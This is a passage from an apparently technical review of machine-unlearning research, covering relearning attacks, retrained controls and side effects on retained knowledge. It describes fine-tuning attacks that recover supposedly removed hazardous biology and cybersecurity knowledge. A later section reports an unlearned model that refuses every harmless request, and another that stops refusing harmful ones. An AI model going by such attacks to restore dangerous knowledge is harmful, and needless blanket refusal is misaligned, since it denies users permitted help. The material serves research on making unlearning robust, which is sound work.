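RepSelect also resisted attacks designed for it. In one, the attacker removed the top 512 directions from their own gradient and trained only in the remaining directions, where RepSelect had made most of its changes. The answer probability reached 2.7% under this attack, compared with 3.8% under ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the idea that related facts contain little information about the remaining directions.

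The later version contradicts CIR's 0.1% rule. Sondej and colleagues varied how much each method could change the model's predictions on ordinary text. The answer probability after relearning was 7.7% with the tightest limit and 0.5% with the loosest. Loosening the limit would not have helped if the attack could reverse all forgetting beyond a small amount of damage. However, the loosest settings also harmed general knowledge.

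### Are low-variance directions specific to the forgotten material?

Sondej and colleagues explain their results by saying that high-variance directions hold general content, such as common words and broad terms like "virus", while low-variance directions hold content specific to the forgotten facts. Their measurements support only the claim about high-variance directions.

In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten components account for 19.3% of the variance on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, a ratio of 4.3. Components 300 to 400 account for 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. By this measure, the top components are more specific to the forget text. In three other models, retain text activated the low-variance components more strongly than forget text did.

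A better explanation is that changing the low-variance directions does less damage to the model's performance on retained text. Each of the top ten components has about twelve times as much retain-set variance as each of components 300 to 400, so a change of the same size to a top component does far more damage. The top components are more typical of the forget set, but the model also uses them heavily for retained text.

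If the aim is to limit damage to the model's other abilities, the developer should use retained text to find the directions to avoid. Results in the later version of *RepSelect* suggest this. Directions from the forget set usually worked better with the original amount of shrinking, but when the shrinking was strengthened by dividing by the squared singular values, directions from the retain set were the best choice or close to it in every test. When Qwen3.5-9B had to forget facts about famous people, the probability after relearning was 23.8% with retain-set directions and 37.5% with forget-set directions.

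This stronger version is also close to the update that raises the forget loss most for a fixed effect on the retain loss. The paper now recommends it, although it loses one advantage of the original method, which needed no retain set.

### Knowledge in the embedding table

MCU, CIR and RepSelect all leave the embedding matrix unchanged. This matrix maps each token to the vector that enters the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that the information it stores about a concept makes relearning easier, and built a method, EMBER, to edit it.

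EMBER collects the embeddings of tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 ordinary sentences, and writes each embedding as a sum of shared features $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$. Only 1% of tokens may use any one feature, so a feature may correspond to a small group such as "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER keeps the features that belong mainly to the concept, has a language model check them, and subtracts them from the concept's own tokens:

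$$e_t \;\mapsto\; e_t-\delta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{concept}} Y_{i,t}\,z_i .$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ removes the concept's component from the embedding. Larger values often worked better, and they reverse the sign of that component. For example, if an embedding contains $2z$, $\delta = 1.5$ leaves $-z$.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP (which suppresses selected features in the MLPs), and with their own MLP editing method, SNMF. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on a few paragraphs about the concept. This table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions after that fine-tuning, where guessing gives 25%.

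| Method | Gemma: alone | With EMBER | Llama: alone | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56 | 47 | 70 | 47 |
| CRISP | 55 | 42 | 76 | 52 |

After RMU, Llama's accuracy was about 22% with or without EMBER. The attack then raised it by 47 points without EMBER and by 25 with it. With SNMF and EMBER, accuracy started higher, at 29%, but rose only to 35%. These are large improvements given that EMBER edits at most 174 tokens, about 0.14% of Llama's vocabulary.

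It is less clear that EMBER works by erasing information. As a control, Suslik and colleagues replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. This deletes everything the embeddings contain about the concept, yet Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly before any relearning, compared with 45.8% for EMBER alone. EMBER's extra effect probably comes from subtracting too much, which gives the later layers an input that points away from the concept.

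The edit also covers only certain English tokens. Suslik and colleagues point out that the same concept remains accessible in other languages. In a model that originally used one matrix for both input and output, such as Gemma, an attacker could copy the unedited output matrix back into the embedding table.

### Every direction at every layer

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), an older method, took the opposite approach to choosing directions. It trained a model so that its hidden states for harmful text resembled random Gaussian noise at every layer. The loss also included gradient ascent on the harmful text and a term that preserved harmless behaviour. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues reported that the model resisted harmful fine-tuning, although not under all conditions. They attributed this resistance to removing information from all layers, not only the last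 few.

The spectral account makes this resistance somewhat surprising. If representations have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, turning them into noise with variance 1 in both mostly changes the first direction, which fine-tuning should restore quickly. The resistance may arise because an attacker has more to repair when every layer has changed. EMBER's results suggest that layers matter as well as directions, since editing a table that the other methods had left alone made relearning much harder.

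A sharper conflict arises with projection methods such as *FG-OrIU* and *LEACE*, which remove a class's main directions or the differences between class means. In language models, Sondej and colleagues found that high-variance components align 20 to 75 times more closely than low-variance components with the difference between the forget and retain means. Projection therefore changes the directions that CIR, MCU and RepSelect are designed to leave unchanged.

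The two groups of methods protect against different attackers. Removing the difference in means stops a linear probe from recognising that a text is about cybersecurity. The selective methods keep that distinction and try to remove the details of each fact, so the same probe would probably still work. A probe for the answers themselves, such as Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative heads, would test CIR and RepSelect better. If neither this probe nor fine-tuning could recover the answers, there would be much better reason to think that the details were gone from the hidden states, and not just hard to reach by gradient descent.

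## If forgotten knowledge comes back, was it there all along?

When fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score on forgotten questions, it may have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the answers again. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but we also need to know how fast a model would learn the answers if it had really lost them. Slow recovery doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because some methods slow fine-tuning without removing anything. Experiments can help distinguish relearning from recovery by keeping the tested answers out of the fine-tuning data, or by running the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge.

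### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine training a model and then unlearning this fact in two worlds, one for each answer. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

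$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

Checking this directly would take many training runs in each world. Deeb and Roger instead split the forgotten facts at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. They choose the facts so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$, then tests it on $V$. If the model answers correctly, it must have got the answers from its weights. Xiao and colleagues' relearning attack, in the previous section, had the same design.

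Deeb and Roger used RMU, gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and training on wrong answers to remove facts from Llama 3 8B. For each kind of fact, the attacker trained on 628 questions, and the test set $V$ had 157. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Much of this knowledge came back even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain why the knowledge survived.

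The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Since the questions have four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a rate below 35% may mean that almost nothing came back. As a control, Deeb and Roger attacked a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%.

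They conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works. This matters for many results in earlier sections, because TOFU and MUSE both use knowledge the model learned by fine-tuning. The evidence comes from only one set of invented facts, though.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their attack could find knowledge that they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. This lowered accuracy to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, someone who answers four-option questions with accuracy $a$ must have on average at least

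$$\ln 4 + a\ln a + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{3}$$

nats of information about each answer. At 83% accuracy this is 0.74 of a possible 1.39 nats. At 25% it is zero, so accuracy at chance is compatible with complete removal but doesn't prove it.

The attack works when a model hides many facts in the same way, so that training on some of them exposes the rest. Deeb and Roger point out that it could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. This may explain the low recovery that Xiao and colleagues and Sondej and Yang report. Their methods are designed to avoid directions that related facts share, so training on one fact should do little to recover another, whether the model has lost the other or only hides it separately. The attack also can't test for a general ability such as coding, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

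### When the attacker trains on the forgotten text

A relearning test on the forget set itself is harder to interpret. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting *reversible* if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set, and *catastrophic* if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. They then asked whether they could use the hidden states to distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting before trying to reverse it.

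One of their measures is the mean PCA distance. At each layer, they find the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary, and locate each model's average activation in that plane. They then average the distance between the original and the changed model across all layers. The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 deletion requests with gradient ascent, followed by relearning on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

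| Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned | Relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned | Relearned | PCA distance: unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three unlearned models performed terribly, but the PCA distance showed in advance which one would not recover. This is useful, but the contrast is extreme because the model that didn't recover had a learning rate at least six times as high as the others.

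The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence of hidden knowledge because the attacker trained on the same text. Several relearned models were more accurate than the original, reaching as high as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the models had extra training on the text. Under either explanation, the attack did more than uncover knowledge the model already had.

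The retain accuracy is much better evidence. At the middle learning rate, it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the attacker trained only on the forget set. A short run on other text could hardly have retaught the model all this, so gradient ascent must have suppressed much of its ability without destroying it.

At the highest learning rate, the forgetting was irreversible, probably because unlearning had damaged the model too much for it to learn. The model reached only 2.1% after training on the same text it was tested on, and an undamaged model that had never seen the text would presumably learn more than that. The result therefore doesn't show that unlearning had cleanly erased the forget set.

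Xu and colleagues also report one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without a general collapse. They used a method that updates only the most influential weights and let the attacker train only on unrelated text. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%. But in their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so the result might not hold against an attacker who has some of the forgotten text. Retain accuracy was also 14 points below the original.

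### Ten networks that never saw the class

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train proper controls. Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without airplanes, each from a different random seed, to measure how much retrained networks differ. They held out another retrained network to check the method.

They compared each unlearned network's representations of airplanes with those of the ten retrained networks, using centred kernel alignment, which gives identical arrangements a score of 1. They also trained linear probes on all ten classes, and ran a relearning attack in which they fine-tuned each network on five airplane photographs until it recognised 90% of new ones. Before the attack, every network except the original labelled almost no airplanes correctly. SSD, one of the methods in the table, weakens the weights that matter most for the forgotten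 class. Amnesiac is an older method.

| Network | Similarity to retrained networks | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) | Epochs to relearn | Runs that recovered | Accuracy on other classes at recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83 |
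| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4 | – | – | – |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7 | – | 0 of 3 | – |

Similarity between pairs of retrained networks ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. The held-out network fell within this range, but none of the unlearned networks did. POUR-D closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original network and the retrained ones. SCRUB made the original network's representations of airplanes less like a retrained network's than they had been before unlearning.

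However, the probe scored almost the same on SCRUB's representations as on a retrained network's. The similarity score depends on the whole arrangement of the airplane vectors, while the probe tests only whether a linear rule can separate them from other classes. A low similarity score therefore isn't evidence that someone can recover the class. Amnesiac had the lowest similarity in the table and a high probe score, but the attack never recovered the class.

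SCRUB's fast relearning is no evidence of hidden knowledge. SCRUB recovered within five epochs, about ten times as fast as the retrained networks, but by then it mislabelled every photograph of other classes. A network can reach 90% accuracy on airplanes by calling everything an airplane, which requires little more than a higher offset for that class. The retrained networks had also lost much of their accuracy on other classes by the time they recovered.

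The SSD and POUR-D networks provide better evidence, because they recovered sooner than the retrained networks and still classified more than three quarters of the other photographs correctly. Something in these networks made airplanes easier to relearn. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because there were only three runs of each method and one POUR-D run never recovered.

Yong and colleagues treat their comparison as a one-sided test. A network outside the range of the retrained networks is measurably different from them, but a network inside that range may still differ in ways the test does not measure.

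### How much can a network relearn about a class it never saw?

Dehghani and colleagues show most clearly why recovery tests need a control. Their test, described earlier, retrains only the head, using random vectors in place of photographs. In CIFAR-10 networks retrained without one class, it raised accuracy on that class from zero to an average of 32.7%, and to 54.1% for the easiest class. These networks can't have contained knowledge of the missing class, so the test must have built a new category from features they had learned from other classes.

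The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after the test, averaged over ten classes per dataset. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 32.0 | 33.5 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 | 69.3 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 |

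Compared with the retrained networks, SCRUB shows no sign of having left anything beyond what any such network can learn, although its result alone would suggest that a third of each CIFAR-10 class remained. Such learning can't explain Bad Teacher's result. The ranking of SCRUB and SalUn reverses between the datasets, so a method's good result on one is a poor predictor of its result on the other.

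Dehghani and colleagues make their own comparison with the retrained network using a score that combines recovery with accuracy on retained classes, and they report the largest difference over the ten classes to capture the worst case. By this measure, even plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 scores +0.18, although its average recovery was slightly below the control's. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even if two networks have forgotten equally well. Comparing one retrained network with another, as Yong and colleagues did, would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

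### Can the geometry predict recovery without an attack?

When a large language model learned something in pretraining, training a reference model without that knowledge is usually too expensive. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) instead use questions about invented people, since no model can know anything about them. They take the hidden state for a question, say about Harry Potter, and subtract the hidden state for the same question with the identifying names replaced. They expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and to scatter if it doesn't. They call this scattering *activation fragmentation*.

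To measure this, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences in each batch, and scale each average to length one. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine between these directions, their mean squared distance is

$$2-2\bar c,$$

which is 0 if they all coincide and 2 if they are perpendicular. In all ten language models tested, the directions were more scattered for TOFU's fictitious authors than for Harry Potter.

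The comparison may not isolate knowledge, because TOFU has only 20 questions about each author, so the 100 questions Peleg and colleagues used must cover at least five people. Removing different names could produce scattered differences even if the model knew about every person. Using 100 questions about a single invented person would be a fairer test.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three concepts, and tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. The correlations with fragmentation depended on the method of recovery:

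- *Examples in the prompt.* The more scattered the directions, the less the model recovered (a rank correlation of −0.51).
- *Automated search for odd strings, and steering.* Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. For both attacks, the correlation had the opposite sign. Recovery rose with related measures of spread, with correlations of 0.45 for the search and 0.48 for steering.
- *Membership inference.* No measure of fragmentation predicted its success.

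Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt work through one coherent direction, while the other two attacks can use many, but they did not test this explanation. The correlation for prompt examples is also based on ranking very small differences, because those examples recovered almost no forgotten knowledge from any of the models. They did not include fine-tuning among the attacks, so measuring the geometry can't yet replace a relearning test.

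### The case for matching a retrained model

Researchers need never-trained models as controls, but this doesn't settle whether an unlearned model should try to resemble one. The best argument that it should comes from the strict definition of unlearning in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024). For every set $B$ of possible weights, it limits how much the probability of ending up in $B$ can differ between unlearning and retraining. In the usual form, the limit is

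$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}\in B)}{P(\theta_{\text{retrained}}\in B)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Any attack on a released model is a procedure that starts from its weights, so the same limit applies to the attack's chance of success. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an attack works on a retrained model 30% of the time, it can work on the unlearned one at most 33% of the time. The limit covers every probe and every kind of fine-tuning, including ones nobody has invented yet. No other goal in the dispute offers such broad protection, but a high similarity score is far from enough to establish that a model has this protection.

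Dolgova and colleagues add an argument about later training. Suppose two networks give the same outputs, and someone updates only their heads with one gradient step on example $i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and $\eta$ is the step size, the scores for example $j$ change by

$$-\eta\,\langle h(x_i), h(x_j)\rangle\, g_i .$$

The two networks respond the same way to every such step only if each of these inner products is the same in both. An unlearned network that matches a retrained one right after deletion may therefore diverge from it as soon as both are trained further.

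### The case for a different geometry

The same formula shows why a developer might want a geometry that no retrained model would have. One-Point Contraction pulls the representations of forgotten photographs towards the origin, which shrinks the inner products between them. An attacker can rescale the vectors, but if they also point in the same direction, a training step on a forgotten airplane changes the scores for a forgotten bird as much as those for the airplane. A retrained network lacks this defence. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, a new head recovered far more from a retrained network than from one that had undergone One-Point Contraction.

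Matching a retrained model may also require learning something new. Dolgova and colleagues prove this with a simple example in which every label is 1 or −1. One input, the shortcut, is always a fixed multiple of the label. The product of two other inputs also carries information about it. Suppose that 1% of the data has to be forgotten. In the other 99%, the product is 0.01 times the label, while in the forget set it is −0.99 times the label. Averaged over all the data, the relationship cancels:

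$$0.99\times 0.01 - 0.01\times 0.99 = 0.$$

A network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never learns to use the product. In the data that remains after deletion, the product always has the same sign as the label. A network retrained on that data learns to use the product, and with enough training the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method would have to create a feature that the original network never had.

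In this example, unlearning with random labels leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature, even if the developer also trains on the retain set. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

The proof works for an arbitrarily small forget set only because the forgotten examples are so unusual. Here the product is 99 times as large in each forgotten example as in a retained one. Most deletion requests probably have a much smaller effect.

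Still, Dolgova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. None of the eight unlearning methods they tested produced features close to those of the retrained networks on the forgotten photographs. Some methods left the features close to the original network's, while others changed them more but still didn't bring them near the retrained networks'.

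They then trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set. The networks whose features differed most from those of the retrained networks generally also differed most in how well they relearned, but some relearned more than the retrained networks and others less. A difference in features therefore does not necessarily mean that the forgotten material is easier to recover.

### Which goal fits which purpose?

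For privacy, the retrained model is the right standard. Someone who asks for a record to be deleted wants nobody to be able to tell that it was ever there. Any unusual treatment of the record can reveal that it was, as with One-Point Contraction on individual SVHN images and CLReg on news articles. A missing feature could also leak information. In Dolgova and colleagues' example, anyone with the retained data could see that the network should have learned to use the product, and infer that the deleted examples contradicted it. This leak would probably be negligible for one record among millions.

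For dangerous knowledge, matching a model retrained without the forget set can be too weak a standard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two tasks that are usually both called unlearning. *Untraining* undoes the effect of particular examples, while *unlearning*, in the paper's narrower sense, removes a behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample. Developers of most existing algorithms had untraining in mind. A model retrained without a sample of dangerous texts may well learn the same behaviour from the remaining training data, just as probes could find 45% of the airplanes in networks that had never trained on one. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained one perfectly and still help someone build a weapon.

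There is also little harm in people seeing that a developer has removed knowledge of how to make a bioweapon, so an unusual geometry is acceptable in this case if it makes the knowledge harder to recover. But it may not make recovery harder. RMU moves hidden states to a place where no retrained model would put them, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge.

Their test is a better measure of success here than similarity to a retrained model. The developer should compare the unlearned model's result with that of an equally capable model that doesn't have the dangerous knowledge. Making the unlearned model harder to teach than that model would add only limited protection, because an attacker could start from another open model.

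## What does reshaping cost the rest of the model?

Whichever goal a developer chooses, moving the representation of a text the model should forget tends to move the representations of other texts too, including some the developer wanted to keep.

### Why neighbours move

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, derive a lower bound on this effect. Let $z_i$ be the representation of a forgotten text, $z_j$ that of another text, and $\Delta\theta$ a small change in the weights. Their *local drift lemma* is

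$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j-z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert .$$

To a first approximation, a weight change $\Delta\theta$ moves each representation by its Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights) times $\Delta\theta$. The lemma assumes that the Jacobians of two texts differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their representations, $z_i$ and $z_j$. The two movements then differ by at most $L\lVert z_j-z_i\rVert\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, so moving the forgotten text's representation also moves those close to it.

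For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, $w=2$, and turns an input $x$ into $z=wx$. The forgotten text has $x=1$ and $z=2$, and a retained text has $x=0.9$ and $z=1.8$. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the Jacobians differ by 0.1 while the values of $z$ differ by 0.2, which gives $L=0.5$. Lowering $w$ by 1 moves the forgotten text's $z$ by 1. By the lemma, the retained text's $z$ must move by at least $1-0.5\times0.2\times1=0.9$, and it moves by exactly 0.9.

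A distant text can still drift, though. A third text with $x=3$ starts at $z=6$, where the bound is negative and so rules nothing out, and it moves by 3. In an appendix, Dahal and colleagues wrongly treat the lemma as an upper limit on the drift of retained text.

The assumption about Jacobians can also fail, because two texts can have the same representation but depend on different weights. This can happen even in a layer with two weights. Let $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with both weights equal to 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give $z=1$, but setting $w_1$ to zero changes $z$ to 0 for the first input and leaves it at 1 for the second.

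Dahal and colleagues found more damage to knowledge similar to what was forgotten. They removed facts drawn from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the retained questions by their average cosine similarity to the forgotten ones. After unlearning, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter and 0.75 in the most similar quarter. They don't report these averages from before unlearning, so the similar questions may have been harder all along. If the figures come from the Llama-3-8B model, whose overall average was 0.852, the middle two quarters must average about 0.90, which is higher than the least similar quarter, so the damage does not rise steadily with similarity.

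Their remedy, NEDS, combines NPO with extra training on the ten facts most similar to each forgotten one. On Mistral-7B, this raised the score on retained facts from 0.717 with NPO alone to 0.839. On Llama-3-8B, the score was lower with NEDS (0.698) than with NPO alone (0.938), but NPO alone had also removed much less of the targeted knowledge. The choice of neighbouring facts may not matter much. When Dahal and colleagues replaced 80% of the neighbours with random entities, the score on retained facts was 0.894, compared with 0.882 for the real neighbours. But the forgetting scores in that test are very different from those in the main experiment, so it is unclear how far the result carries over.

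### One word in a harmless question

A harmless question can also contain a word that is common in the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* replaced one wrong option in each of MMLU's general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget texts. The original Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered questions, probably because the new option is usually easy to rule out.

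The table gives accuracy in percent. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal over the forgotten answer, and MSE and KL are retain losses that compare the model's outputs with the original model's.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | With the word | With the word, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
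| NPO, KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO, MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The ordinary scores barely show this weakness. One irrelevant word lowers RMU's score by nearly ten points and DPO's to the level of guessing. Output-level methods mostly do worse than representation-level ones, so the weakness comes from unlearning in general rather than reshaping in particular.

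The paper compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. RMU trains the model to send forget-set tokens to a random target, and those tokens can cause the same shift when they appear in a question about history. Accuracy on the altered questions fell as the researchers lengthened the target vector by raising $c$ in RMU or $\beta$ in Adaptive RMU. The longer targets that helped Adaptive RMU forget in later layers therefore also reduced accuracy on these questions.

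The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation, adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the frozen original model's hidden state for each retained text. The unlearned model then has to match this noisy state. It is less obvious than the paper suggests why this should help RMU. If the noise enters at the layer where the retain loss acts, has variance $\nu$ and covers $d$ coordinates, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)-\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2 + d\,\nu .$$

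The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the average gradient is the same as without noise. Any benefit must come from the randomness of the individual training steps. For the output-level methods, the noise passes through the later layers before the loss compares the outputs, so it can change the average target as well.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that noise training cancels the word's effect is at most one half. The formula gives about 35% if the noise has the same variance as the word's disturbance and the loss is equally sensitive with and without the word.

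Still, the measured gains in reliability on harmless questions are large for several methods, and Adaptive RMU recovers almost completely. But the noise also slightly weakens forgetting. RMU's accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 28.2% to 29.8%, and models trained with noise relearned the forgotten material faster when fine-tuned.

### Behaviours that come with the direction

RMU's target is random, but it could be a direction that already means something to the model. The experiments in *Beyond Forgetting* replace it with a concept vector $\lambda$. To find one for truthfulness, for example, the researchers trained a logistic regression on layer-7 hidden states to separate true answers from false ones, and scaled its weight vector to length one. They then trained the model to move each forgotten text from $h_0(x)$ to one of two targets:

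$$\text{addition: } h_0(x)+c\,\lambda, \qquad\quad \text{ablation: } h_0(x)-c\,\langle h_0(x),\lambda\rangle\,\lambda .$$

The forget texts were WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, and the retain texts came from Wikipedia. Addition with the truthfulness vector works as an unlearning method. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 28.2%, while the model's MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 54.9%. The next table shows what else changed, in percent.

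| Behaviour | Model and target | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | Llama-3-8B, addition | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuses harmful requests | Llama-3-8B, ablation | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| Picks the truthful answer | Zephyr-7B, addition | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Names a country's capital without instructions | Zephyr-7B, addition | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
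| Recognises negative film reviews | Mistral-7B, addition | 95.3 | 93.9 | 55.4 |

The loss moves the model's representations of texts about biology and hacking in the direction of refusal. This shift evidently spreads to ordinary instructions, which look very different from the Wikipedia passages in the retain set, so the model refuses harmless requests even though no term in the loss trains it to.

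The usual benchmark, MMLU, would not show that a model refuses everything, though I expect most developers would notice. The Llama model that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% before. MMLU tests which of four options the model ranks highest, and a model can rank them well while being useless as an assistant. Many unlearning papers use MMLU as their main measure of retained ability, so their results could fail to show this kind of damage.

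The loss of refusals is more dangerous, because a developer might remove some hazardous biology knowledge and end up with a model that helps with almost any other harmful request. However, this result came from an extreme setting. Projecting out a direction takes $c=1$, but the Llama run used $c=60$, which gives the target −59 times the original component along $\lambda$ and so strongly reverses the component instead of ablating it.

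Random directions can also do harm. Adding a random vector cut the share of positive reviews that Mistral-7B recognised from 89.8% to 6.1%, because the model answered neither "positive" nor "negative" in 93.2% of cases. Some of the changes in behaviour may therefore be due to general disruption. The refusal results are the most convincing because the random direction had almost no effect there.

The researchers acknowledge that both versions may mask knowledge without erasing it. Addition in particular, like LUNAR's shared shift, preserves the differences between forgotten texts at that layer.

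### Ripples among private facts

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how forgetting spreads between private details that have no obvious connection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and publicly released emails from the energy company Enron. They then tried 19 unlearning methods on a fifth of the personal details in the emails, such as addresses, and tested the model on all the personal details.

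Before unlearning, the model revealed 14.53% of the private details when asked directly. After gradient ascent, it revealed 0.49% of the fifth chosen for unlearning and 0.43% of the others. The effect on the others is useful if the developer wants to remove every private detail but can find only some of them, though it would be a problem if the others were facts worth keeping. However, all the questions follow one template, so the model may partly have learned to stop answering questions of that form.

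To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of each untargeted detail fell, and correlated this with three kinds of similarity to the targeted details:

- For gradient similarity, the correlation was 0.73 with gradient ascent and 0.55 with NPO.
- For the similarity of hidden states, it reached at most 0.36, in the last hidden layer.
- For closeness in the network of who emailed whom, it was about −0.05.

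The first result is close to what calculus predicts. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the prediction loss on the targeted details, one step of gradient ascent changes the weights by $\eta\,\bar g$. The loss on another detail with gradient $g_j$ then rises by about $\eta\,\langle\bar g,g_j\rangle$, which is the gradient similarity measure times a constant. The comparison also favours gradients because their measure includes each gradient's length, while the hidden-state measure uses only angles. But the finding fits the two-weight example. Removing one fact affects another when both depend on the same weights, and similar representations are only a rough guide to whether they do.

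Chen and colleagues also used gradient similarity to help choose what to unlearn. Gradient ascent on the 10% of private details that ranked highest by this measure left 32.19% recoverable by fine-tuning, about the same as gradient ascent on a random 50%. The ranking compares each detail with the average gradient of the whole private set, but Chen and colleagues assume elsewhere that the developer has only part of that set.

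### Changing the middle layers moderately

RMU resisted fine-tuning best in the same study. After training on 50 examples, the attacker recovered 18% of the targeted details and 20% of the others. The same attack recovered 61% from the model before unlearning, 13% from a retrained model, and over 50% from models treated with most other methods. But RMU's score on questions about the retained news fell from 27.35 to 8.35, while its MMLU score fell only from 52.6% to 50.5%. Part of the resistance may come from this damage, since a model that answers questions badly will also reveal fewer addresses.

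Chen and colleagues then compared hidden states before and after unlearning, layer by layer. NPO left them almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28, while RMU had altered them considerably by layer 20. They concluded that the best compromise is a moderate change in the middle layers, which reaches deeper than NPO's changes and does less harm than RMU's.

To test this, they replaced RMU's random target with the hidden states of the model from before it learned the private details:

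$$L = \sum_{\ell\ge \ell_0} \alpha_\ell\,\lVert h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 .$$

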